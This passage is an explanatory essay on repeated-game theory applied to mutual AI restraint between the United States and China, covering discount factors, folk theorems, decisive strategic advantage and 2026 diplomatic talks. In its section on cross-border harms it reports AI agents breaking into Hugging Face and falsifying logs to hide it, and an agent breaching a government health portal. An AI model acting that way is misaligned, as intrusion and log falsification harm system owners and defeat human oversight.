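# The shadow of the future and mutual AI restraint between rival states

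## Why rival states might limit AI, and what could make the limits hold

The shadow of the future is how much expected future dealings influence a choice made today. The term is used in the theory of repeated games, which studies people, firms or governments that repeatedly face the same choice with the same partner. Its central idea is that two self-interested parties can keep a bargain without outside enforcement, provided each expects to lose the other's later cooperation if it cheats now. This is relevant to the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, which have begun to talk about the dangers of AI while competing to build the most capable systems. Here, restraint means keeping to a limit on AI development, whether or not the two governments have written it down, and racing is the opposite.

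### What restraint could mean

A cap on training compute would limit how many calculations developers may use to build a single model. Compute is convenient to cap because the largest training runs need many thousands of specialised chips, and the chips need buildings and power supplies that a rival's satellites and spies have some chance of finding. But developers keep finding ways to get a more capable model out of the same amount of computation, so a fixed cap would restrict capabilities less over time.

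A pause would halt work on a class of systems, such as models that can carry out AI research without human direction, until both governments judged it safe to continue. That class is hard to define because nobody has built such systems yet. The idea has some support in the US Congress. In November 2026, Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, according to the American broadcaster VOA.

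States could ban particular uses of AI without restricting its development. Joe Biden, then US president, and Xi Jinping set a precedent in November 2024 when they agreed that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, published by the Czech news site Centrum.cz. Such a ban is easy to announce but hard to verify, because the banned application may be software deep inside a military command system.

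Rivals might want such limits because some of the harm from AI crosses borders. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA cites both cases in a report on the US–China talks. In the same report, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, gives the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Such an accident in an American laboratory could shut down a Chinese hospital, or the other way round, so each government has a stake in how careful the other is, though each also has a stake in being ahead.

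### Why no court or police force could enforce a limit

No authority can enforce an agreement between the United States and China the way a state enforces a court's ruling against a firm that breaks a contract. The United Nations Security Council can impose binding sanctions, but both countries are permanent members, and either can veto a resolution against itself. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have consented to its jurisdiction, and if the loser refuses to comply, the winner must turn to the Security Council. Nicaragua did so in 1986 after winning a case against the United States, which vetoed the resolution.

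Neither government shows any wish to change this. In a joint declaration issued in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin described state consent as being of "paramount importance" and said that the International Criminal Court "and other similar bodies" must not abuse their jurisdiction. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, reads the text as an agreement among three leaders that none of them should answer to anyone. His tone is scathing, but the wording he quotes supports this reading. None of the three countries belongs to the International Criminal Court, as JNS's *Trump, Xi and Putin issue ‘peace declaration’ at historic summit* notes, and the court tries individuals rather than states in any case.

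A treaty would not by itself provide an enforcer. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 and left the two largest arsenals without a cap for the first time in more than half a century, as Croucher reports. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023, and no tribunal could order it back. A third country cannot act as the enforcer either. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt an AI safety pact at its November 2027 summit in Manchester, but he would need American and Chinese approval, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico.

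A limit between the two powers would therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each government would prefer keeping it to breaking it, given how it expects the other to respond.

### The dilemma in a single round

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to describe the difficulty. Suppose that each government chooses once between restraint and racing, without knowing the other's choice. A government that races while its rival holds back gets the temptation payoff, T = 5. If both hold back, each gets the reward, R = 3. If both race, each gets the punishment payoff, P = 1. A government that holds back while its rival races gets the sucker's payoff, S = 0. Higher payoffs are better, and the numbers are only illustrative. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the United States' payoff and the second is China's.

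| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the table, if Beijing shows restraint, Washington gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by racing. If Beijing races, Washington gets 0 by showing restraint and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore better for Washington whatever Beijing does. The payoffs are symmetrical, so Beijing reasons the same way. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

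A pledge of restraint between the two presidents does not help, because it leaves the payoffs in the table unchanged. Each state still does better by racing, whether or not the other keeps its word. Better information about the rival's intentions does not help either, because racing is the better choice even when a state is certain its rival will hold back.

The argument assumes that both governments rank the payoffs T > R > P > S. The ranking of R above P, which means that both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, is open to dispute. A government that expects to win the race, or that thinks the dangers are small, may prefer mutual racing. It then faces no dilemma, and the prospect of future dealings will not persuade it to accept a limit it does not want. Some of Trump's remarks suggest that this may be his position. VOA reports that at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit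 in Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need watching, and opposed any "globalist regulation" of it. Other remarks of his, described below, point the other way.

Racing alone may instead be worth much less than 5, because a reckless winner can suffer from its own accident. Models of shared risk cover how this changes the game.

### What repetition changes

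Washington and Beijing will repeatedly choose whether to limit AI or race, and each can base its next choice on what the other did last time. A period here is the time a government needs to notice a breach and respond. Suppose both start with restraint, and each intends to race forever if the other breaks the limit.

A government that keeps the limit collects 3 in every period, while one that breaks it collects 5 in the first period and 1 in every later period, because the rival then races too. Their totals are level at 6 after two periods, and the government that kept the limit gains 2 more than the other in each period after that. The payoffs in each round are the same as before, but racing is no longer the obvious choice, because breaking the limit gains 2 now but loses 2 in every later period.

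That tally gives a point in the third period the same value as a point today, which few governments would accept. If a government values the future less than a certain amount, called the critical discount factor, the later losses no longer outweigh the immediate gain, and cheating becomes the better choice. The argument also holds only if the rival can see the breach and respond to it. A secret training run that goes unnoticed for three years makes each period three years long and delays the punishment accordingly. A breach that gave one side a decisive advantage, a lead so large that the other could no longer catch up or retaliate, would remove the punishment altogether.

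### Where the talks stand

The present round of talks began in May 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing and their countries agreed to new discussions on AI safety, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Negotiators took up AI again in September, alongside trade, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Trump's aims were modest. Before the meeting he said of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

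At the September summit, the governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence", and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. A White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) described the dialogue's purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government had made clear which incidents would call for use of the channel or what each would tell the other.

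Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side. A cap on compute would need the same two steps, with more at stake in each. The United States has done little on the first step so far, since Trump's September accord with leading AI companies is voluntary. The companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have an independent committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

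By November the agenda had grown a little. On the 10th, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against overestimating how far their interests coincide.

Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. Earlier rules covered shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies had got round them by renting computing power in other countries. The new rule requires a licence to export covered chips to any data centre in the world that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of chip power. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is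 in China. The threshold applies to a single site or several linked ones, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. It equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites the news site TechCrunch. The rule shows that officials can write a numerical limit on compute and make data centres account for their customers. But the United States wrote it to hold China back and accepted no ceiling of its own, so it is not an example of restraint.

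Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans must be involved in any major military operation, and that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. Beijing's foreign ministry spoke only of keeping AI under human control and mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is hard to tell whether a side has broken a promise this loose, so the promise gives the other side little to reciprocate.

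The same day, Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI because the technology "may be too super". This was a change of tone, as he had previously argued that regulation would help China win. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

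As of early December 2026, the two governments have a dialogue, an agreement to open an incident channel, an unwritten understanding about military decisions and a promise of guardrails. They have announced no limit on AI development itself, such as a cap on compute or a pause on any class of system. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks even the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. In remarks that VOA reported, he argues that the United States is ahead and that China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

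Trade already shows something like the logic of repeated play. China's Commerce Ministry complained that the November chip rule violated the leaders' understandings and threatened unspecified countermeasures. Then, on 24 November, it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that manufacturers need for chips and weapons. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, as saying that Beijing was showing "some patience" and still had many options. Beijing has other reasons for calm, including a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027, so the case is weak evidence that reciprocity alone keeps the truce. It does show a government holding a punishment in reserve and letting the other side know.

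Beijing can wait in a dispute over minerals because it will still be able to retaliate next month. A government that kept to a limit on AI while its rival broke out might lose that ability. Whether such a limit holds may therefore depend on whether each side values future dealings more than the gain from breaking out first.

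## How future reciprocity sustains restraint

A self-enforcing limit can hold even if a government values the future less than the present. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a short calculation gives the minimum weight the government must place on the future.

### The condition for restraint

Suppose again that Washington and Beijing would each answer a breach by racing for ever, a strategy called grim trigger. Both also discount the future. A point in the next period is worth δ points now, where δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A point two periods ahead is worth δ², and so on. If Washington always keeps the limit, it gets R in every period, which is worth

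R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

If Washington breaks the limit today, it gets T once. Beijing then races for ever, Washington can do no better than race too, and it gets P in every later period:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Washington keeps the limit if R / (1 − δ) is at least as large as T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

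δ ≥ δ* = (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the critical discount factor δ* is 2/4, or 1/2. At that value, the total later losses from a breach equal the immediate gain. The table shows how the two totals change with δ.

| δ | Value of keeping the limit | Value of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

The same condition rules out a breach planned for later, because after any number of peaceful periods a government faces the same choice it faced at the start. The threat of punishment is also believable, because a government whose rival races does better by racing too.

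Grim trigger is a harsh rule for two governments that may misread each other, since a single mistaken accusation ends the limit for good. If the discount factor δ is high enough, a temporary punishment also deters cheating. After a breach, both sides race for a fixed number of periods and then return to restraint. Two periods of racing outweigh the gain from cheating when δ is 0.7 or 0.9, and three do when it is 0.55. One period is never enough with these payoffs, because the loss of 2 comes a period later than the gain of 2 and is therefore discounted.

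Tit-for-tat, which starts with restraint and then copies the rival's last move, is even more forgiving but requires more patience. A government facing it can cheat once, accept the sucker's payoff in the next period and then return to mutual restraint, earning 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and then 3. Cheating this way is unprofitable only if δ is at least 2/3.

### The folk theorem and its assumptions

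The result also holds in many other games. An equilibrium of a single round is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to such an equilibrium by threatening to return to it forever if anyone deviates. Here, mutual racing is the single-round equilibrium, and both governments prefer mutual restraint.

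*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) widened the range of outcomes that two patient players can sustain to include any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the other could force on it. The proof uses punishments of limited length, with further punishment for a player that fails to carry out its part of the punishment. For the limit on AI, this adds no new outcomes, because a government that races gets at least 1 whatever its rival does, and 1 is also the payoff from mutual racing.

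Fudenberg and Maskin give a prisoner's dilemma in which δ* is also 1/2. Below that value the players race in every period, and at 1/2 many other equilibria appear, including grim trigger. But permanent racing remains an equilibrium at every discount factor, since neither side gains by holding back alone. Two very patient governments could therefore race forever, each correctly expecting the other to do so.

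The theorem assumes that breaches are visible and that the victim can still punish them. It also assumes that the players face the same game each time, or at least one in which the temptation to defect does not grow faster than the rewards of cooperation.

Later work relaxed the assumption that players can see each other's breaches. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) studied players who see only a public signal that depends partly on chance. Patient players can still sustain cooperation, provided that a deviation by one player produces a different pattern of signals from a deviation by another. Suppose the only public evidence of a breach were a wave of cyberattacks by AI agents of unknown origin. If a reckless American laboratory and a reckless Chinese one would cause the same wave, neither government could direct its punishment at the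 guilty side. Evidence of where large clusters of chips are running would also be imperfect, but it would point to one country.

### What goes into the discount factor

Three things determine δ: how impatient a government is, how likely the relationship is to end, and how long a breach goes unanswered. Suppose a government values a point a year from now at β of a point today, and puts the chance that the relationship lasts another year at s. If that last delay, the response lag, is L years, then

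δ = (β × s)^L.

If β = 0.8 and s = 0.6, the yearly weight on the future is 0.48. With a response lag of one year, δ is also 0.48, just below the 1/2 needed, so the limit fails. With a six-month lag, δ is the square root of 0.48, about 0.69, and the limit holds. Perfect patience (β = 1) with the one-year lag would raise δ only to 0.6, so in this example halving the lag does more for restraint than perfect patience.

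Halving the lag between a breach and the rival's response raises δ as much as halving both the yearly rate of impatience and the yearly rate at which such relationships break down. It does not change δ*, the lowest δ at which restraint can be sustained, as long as the benefits of racing build up steadily over time. In that case, a period half as long halves both the gain from a breach and the loss in each later period. Speed helps less if a breach brings a prize that the cheater keeps however fast the rival responds.

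The formula also gives the longest lag that restraint can survive when δ* is 1/2.

| Value today of a point one year ahead (β × s) | Longest response lag that restraint survives |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 years |
| 0.8 | 3.1 years |
| 0.5 | 1 year |
| 0.25 | 6 months |
| 0.1 | 3.6 months |

Governments that expect little from the future can still maintain a mutual limit if they can detect and answer a breach within weeks. After detecting a possible breach, the injured side must confirm it, decide how to respond and carry out the response. If the response is a large training run of its own, it may first have to find the chips and power. A sanction that is already drafted works faster. China's suspended mineral export curbs may be an example, since Beijing can reinstate them without building anything.

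### A known last round

The argument so far assumes that the relationship has no fixed end. If both governments instead know that the limit will matter for exactly ten periods, restraint never starts, even if neither discounts the future at all. In the tenth period there is no future cooperation to lose, so both race. In the ninth, both know that racing will follow whatever they do, so they race then too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth period and so on back to the first, a process game theorists call unravelling.

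A last round arises when both sides expect the limit to fail after a certain date. A treaty's expiry date does not create one by itself, because governments can renew the treaty. Even an endless game can have a last round, if the players foresee that cooperation will eventually stop being worthwhile. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) describes an endless prisoner's dilemma in which the discount factor starts close to 1 and falls towards 1/2. With a temptation payoff of 5, a reward of 2 and a punishment of 0, the only equilibrium is to defect in every period, however patient the players are at the start. If the temptation payoff is 4 instead, they can cooperate for ever. This is because the formula for δ* gives 0.6 in the first case, which the discount factor eventually falls below, and 0.5 in the second, which it approaches but never reaches.

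Unravelling requires the end date to be common knowledge, meaning that both sides know it, each knows the other knows it, and so on without limit. If the relationship might end after any period, the chance of its ending is part of δ and the ordinary condition applies. Even when the end is fixed, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* finds that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. Washington and Beijing have nothing like common knowledge of when, or whether, AI will make a limit pointless.

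Restraint can also survive a known end if the last round has more than one possible equilibrium. Benoit and Krishna's *Finitely Repeated Games* (1985) proved a folk theorem for games with a long but fixed number of rounds. Their 1998 paper describes the theorem's conditions as each player having distinct equilibrium payoffs in the single round. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet that condition, since mutual racing is its only equilibrium.

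Suppose, though, that either government could also break off relations altogether, that the lost trade would leave each with −2, and that neither could repair the break alone. Mutual racing and a complete break are now both equilibria of the final round. In a two-round game, the governments can agree to show restraint in the first round and race in the second, but to break off relations in the second if either cheats in the first. Keeping the limit brings 3 and then 1, while cheating brings 5 and then −2, so restraint in the first round holds if δ is at least 2/3. Benoît and Krishna conclude in the 1998 paper that having a severe enough threat at the end of the game matters much more than the number of rounds. By that standard, trade and other ties outside AI could help the United States and China keep a limit that both expect to be temporary, provided that each would carry out a threat to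 break those ties.

Restraint can also survive in a game of known length if one side is unsure what the other is like. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) assumes that one player sees a small chance, q, that the other can only play tit-for-tat. Suppose Beijing has this doubt about Washington. If a self-interested Washington races while Beijing is restrained, it reveals that it is not bound to tit-for-tat, and both race from then on. Washington therefore imitates tit-for-tat while enough rounds remain, and Beijing benefits from cooperating. The paper proves that the number of rounds in which either side races has an upper limit, which depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game.

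But the ceiling can be high. With the payoffs used here and q at one in ten, their formula guarantees that Washington keeps up the imitation as long as more than 62 rounds remain, or more than 602 with q at one in a hundred. They stress that the bound is loose and describe a case in which racing should appear only in the last round. Still, 62 rounds last a little over a year if governments can answer a breach within a week, and 62 years if they need a year. A short response lag helps here too, because it fits more rounds into the time available.

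Kreps and colleagues also considered players who each suspect that the other would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit it. A government that feared an accident in its own laboratories might have such preferences. Restraint until near the end is then possible but not guaranteed, and it is impossible if only one side's preferences are in doubt. Washington and Beijing would therefore each need to think that the other might sincerely want the limit. All arguments of this type call for caution because, as Fudenberg and Maskin show, a theorist can generate every outcome possible in an endless game by choosing the right kind of oddity for players to suspect in a rival. The approach explains how restraint could survive a known end, but it does not predict that it will.

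### Restraint in the laboratory

Economists have tested these ideas on people playing for money. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó recruited 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, and paired them anonymously by computer, with no two people meeting in more than one game. In half of the sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued, and the chance of another round was 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, players knew that the game would last exactly one, two or four rounds, matching the average lengths of the dice games. This let him separate the effect of an open-ended game from the effect of a longer one.

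After some practice, players cooperated 9% of the time when there was no chance of another round, 27% when the chance was 1/2 and 37% when it was 3/4. In the first round, 46% cooperated if the game had a 3/4 chance of continuing, against 35% if they knew it would last four rounds. By the fourth round, cooperation had fallen to 35% and 11%, respectively. As the theory predicts, a known end reduced cooperation, though some people cooperated even in the last round.

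Dal Bó also compared two versions of the game with slightly different payoffs, each with a 1/2 chance of another round. By the formula above, the threshold δ* was about 0.45 in the first version, so the theory allowed mutual cooperation, and 0.54 in the second, so the theory ruled it out. Both players cooperated in 19% of rounds in the first version and 3% in the second. Cooperation was more common where the theory allowed it, but even there at least one player defected in about four out of five rounds.

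The pattern holds up across many experiments. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette 2016, published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2018) surveyed 15 papers and pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people. After 15 games, 53% cooperated in the opening round when δ was high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, against 17% when it was not. Because nearly half of experienced players still defected at once when cooperation was an equilibrium, Dal Bó and Fréchette reject the common assumption that players will cooperate whenever they can sustain it.

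Part of the reason is the sucker's payoff, S, which is missing from the formula for δ*. The formula rests on the assumption that the rival will start with restraint. A government that is unsure of this has to weigh the risk of being the only one to hold back. If it thinks its rival is equally likely to play grim trigger and to race from the start, restraint is the better choice only if δ is at least 0.6, given the payoffs used here. At a δ of 0.55, the government would need to be about 69% confident that its rival will play grim trigger, and at 0.9, only 6% confident.

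Economists call cooperation risk dominant when it is the better choice against a player who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. In the pooled data, 63% of experienced players cooperated when it was risk dominant and 20% when it was not. Even when it was risk dominant, most people defected in some games, and cooperation was high only when the conditions favoured it by a wide margin. Governments negotiating a limit would therefore want a discount factor well above δ*, and would gain from anything that reduced their losses if a rival did not reciprocate their restraint.

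Experience also affects cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that, for one set of payoffs, raising the chance of another round from about 10% to about 90% increases cooperation in the opening round by 13 percentage points in a person's first game and by 61 points in the fifteenth. People who had just met a cooperative partner were 12 points more likely to cooperate with the next one. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), an earlier experiment by the same economists, each subject played between 23 and 77 games, and cooperation fell to low levels where it could not be an equilibrium.

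Washington and Beijing are closer to players in their first game, when a long future made only a modest difference, than to players who have had 15 practice games with different partners. Unlike those first-time players, though, both governments know the history of nuclear arms control and have expert advisers. The experiments are also a weak guide to states because the players were mostly students, the stakes were small, nearly all the games were short, and in the pooled experiments everyone saw every move. Dal Bó reports that when Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette gave players only a noisy signal of each other's moves, cooperation fell as the noise grew. Rival powers will probably find it harder to establish trust than these players did.

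### From repeated games to rival states

The political scientist Robert Axelrod did the most to bring this reasoning into the study of international politics. He invited game theorists to submit computer strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The first tournament had 14 entrants and the second had 62, and tit-for-tat won both. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), he used the results to explain the "live and let live" system on the Western Front in the First World War, where British and German units that faced each other for weeks often avoided shooting to kill. The truces broke down when commanders ordered regular raids, which the units could not fake.

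The tournaments' conditions favored cooperation. In the second, the chance of another round was 0.99654, far above the 1/2 needed to sustain cooperation with these payoffs. Axelrod also ran a simulation in which successful strategies displaced unsuccessful ones. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, attributed the success of cooperation there to the limited set of strategies that Axelrod had allowed. In Nachbar's new simulations, which kept the incentives of the finite game, other strategies eventually exploited and eliminated cooperation, although partial cooperation could last for a long time first.

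*Cooperation under Anarchy* (1986), a collection edited by the political scientist Kenneth Oye, applied the theory to cases in security and economics. In it, Axelrod and Robert Keohane listed four things that strengthen the shadow of the future: long time horizons, regular stakes, reliable information about what others do, and quick feedback when they change course. These closely match the conditions above. A cap on AI development is naturally weak on all four, because transformative systems may arrive soon, the stakes may jump, and software work is easy to hide.

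Realists, who see states as competitors for power and security, objected that the theory has the payoffs wrong. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco argued that states care about how much they gain compared with others, because a partner that gains more today may be a stronger enemy tomorrow. He proposed that a state subtracts from its own payoff some fraction k of the gap by which its partner does better, and adds the same fraction of any gap in its own favour. With the payoffs used here, mutual restraint and mutual racing are still worth 3 and 1, because they leave no gap. But racing alone is now worth 5 + 5k, and the critical discount factor becomes

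δ* = (2 + 5k) / (4 + 5k).

The minimum discount factor that sustains restraint rises from 0.5 when k, the weight on relative gains, is 0 to 0.69 when k is 0.5 and 0.78 when k is 1. Concern for relative gains makes restraint harder to sustain in this symmetrical game, but sufficiently patient states can still maintain it.

An unequal bargain is more vulnerable. Suppose a limit gives the United States 2.5 points per period and China 3.5, perhaps because it freezes an American lead. If k is 1.5 or more, the United States values that limit no more than mutual racing, so no amount of patience will make it accept. This could be a real obstacle. In Chris McGuire's view, the United States is ahead and China expects to catch up, so each side might see a cap at current levels as a worse deal for itself than for the other.

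Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that concern about relative gains blocks cooperation only in special cases, chiefly when two states care a great deal about the gap between them and little about their own gains. The effect weakens quickly with more states, because a country that refuses a deal with one partner may fall behind others that accept. His argument is less reassuring for AI than for trade among many countries, since only two countries lead in AI and each regards the other as its main rival.

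Robert Powell's reply, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), applies more directly. Powell assumed that states care only about their own welfare and asked when a partner's larger gain should still worry them. In his model, it matters when the partner can use the gain against them later, which is possible when the losses from fighting are small enough to make an attack worthwhile. Cooperation then breaks down, although neither state cares about relative gains for their own sake. When the losses from fighting are too large to justify an attack, the same gap does little harm. For AI, the strength of the objection therefore depends on what a lead would allow its holder to do to the other side.

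## What a decisive advantage does to the calculation

The most extreme form of the lead that worried Powell would settle the contest for good. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sytsma 2026, *Decisive Economic Advantage*). *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest 2026) stresses permanence in its definition, under which the holder can get its way through every form of power indefinitely.

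A limit on AI can fail if one breach might give a state a lead that its rival can neither reverse nor punish, even if that lead falls well short of world domination.

### A breach that the rival cannot punish

The folk theorem assumes that the victim of a breach can still punish it. If Beijing breaks a limit and gains a decisive advantage before Washington responds, Washington can race in return, but its racing no longer hurts Beijing. The threat of punishment therefore deters Beijing only to the extent that the breach might not produce that advantage.

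Patell and Guest make the same point about reputation. A state with a decisive advantage might no longer need other states' cooperation, so those states would have little left to withhold. Patell and Guest think the loss of reputation would still matter, but probably too little to make a promise credible.

A government that discovered the breach early enough could try to punish it before the advantage took hold, by sabotaging or attacking data centres. According to Patell and Guest, experts disagree widely about how likely such an attack would be. An attack is a far more dangerous punishment than racing. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

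### The condition for restraint when a breach can win

The calculation for grim trigger needs only one change. The version below is an illustration worked out from the same payoffs, and neither the formula nor its numbers come from a published model. Suppose that Washington breaks the limit and gets T in the first period, as before. With chance q, the breach gives it a decisive advantage worth w in every later period. With chance 1 − q, the breach fails to do so, and both sides race for ever. The breach is then worth

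T + δ[P + q(w − P)] / (1 − δ).

Keeping the limit is still worth R / (1 − δ). Comparing the two and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ δ* = (T − R) / (T − P − q(w − P)).

If q is 0, this is the old formula. The table gives δ* for three values of the prize, with T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1.

| Chance that a breach wins (q) | w = 6 | w = 11 | w = 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
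| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 1 | none |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | none | none |

With a prize of 11, a one-in-ten chance of winning raises the critical discount factor from 1/2 to 2/3. At a one-in-five chance it reaches 1, so a government would have to value the distant future as much as the present, and at any higher chance no amount of patience is enough to sustain restraint.

In the original game, patience favours restraint because the cheater gains once and loses for ever. Here a breach also brings a chance of a permanent gain, which a patient state values highly. When q is 0.3 and w is 11, the periods after a breach are worth 4 points each on average, compared with 3 under restraint. Breaking the limit is then better by 3 points in total if δ is 0.5 and by 11 points if δ is 0.9, so a longer horizon makes the breach more tempting.

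The turning point comes where the average payoff per period after a breach, P + q(w − P), equals R. With these payoffs, that happens when q is 2/(w − 1). Beyond that point, faster detection cannot preserve a limit just by raising δ, because δ never exceeds 1. It must also reduce the chance of winning, and "What could lengthen the horizon" discusses ways to do that. If a decisive advantage is worth less than 3 per period, enough patience can always sustain the limit, even when a breach is certain to win.

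The formula assumes that the cheater has only one chance to win, though in a continuing race either side might pull ahead later. It also assumes that q is the same in every period and leaves out the possibility that the winner suffers from its own technology.

It also leaves out what losing would be like, because a government that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to think about it. A less trusting government does. Suppose that losing is worth −9 per period. A race that each side is equally likely to win then averages 1 per period, which matches P. Suppose also that the government thinks its rival is as likely to race from the start as to play grim trigger, the test used earlier for risk dominance. Holding back is the better choice only if

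δ ≥ 3 / (5 − 20q).

That is 0.6 when q is 0, as before, but 0.75 when q is 0.05 and 1 when q is 0.1. Doubt about the rival therefore halves the highest chance of a decisive breach at which restraint can hold, from one in five to one in ten. When a government is uncertain about its rival, fear of losing may weaken restraint as much as hope of winning does.

### Permanent and temporary leads

In a stochastic game, today's choices affect which game the players face tomorrow. Prajit Dutta's *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (1995) extended the folk theorem to this setting. Of the conditions his theorem requires, the important one here is that the payoffs achievable over the long run do not depend on the starting state.

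An arms race in which leads come and go can satisfy that condition, but one that ends in a decisive advantage cannot, because nothing the loser does afterward can restore mutual restraint or even an equal race. Mathematically, a decisive advantage is an absorbing state, meaning the game never leaves it once it enters.

Restraint can hold when a breach would bring a long but temporary lead, even where it would fail if the lead were permanent. Suppose that the winner's advantage has a 20% chance of ending after each period, so that it lasts five periods on average, and that both sides then race for ever. With q at 0.3 and w at 11, the critical discount factor is about 0.82. With a permanent advantage and the same figures, no discount factor was high enough. A patient government keeps the limit when the prize is temporary because the years of mutual racing afterwards eventually outweigh it.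 Even if the breach were certain to win, a government with δ at 0.96 would keep the limit.

The duration of a lead matters as much as its size. Patell and Guest point out that foreign governments might expect an American advantage to be temporary because they would catch up in AI or gain some other strategic advantage.

### Formal models of the AI race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a version of this game at RAND, an American research organisation. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. They argue that the standard repeated game misses an essential feature of the race, which is that AGI arrives once and ends the game.

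In their model, two countries choose in each round between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. AGI fails to arrive in a given round with chance p. When it does arrive, the first country to have it gets A and the other gets B. Countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to be first, while a country that keeps to the baseline as its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. Rounds without AGI pay ordinary returns: C each if both keep to the baseline, D each if both accelerate, and F to a country that accelerates alone. Acceleration also brings a shared cost of catastrophe, which belongs with the models of shared risk discussed later. Without that cost, grim trigger sustains the baseline pace if

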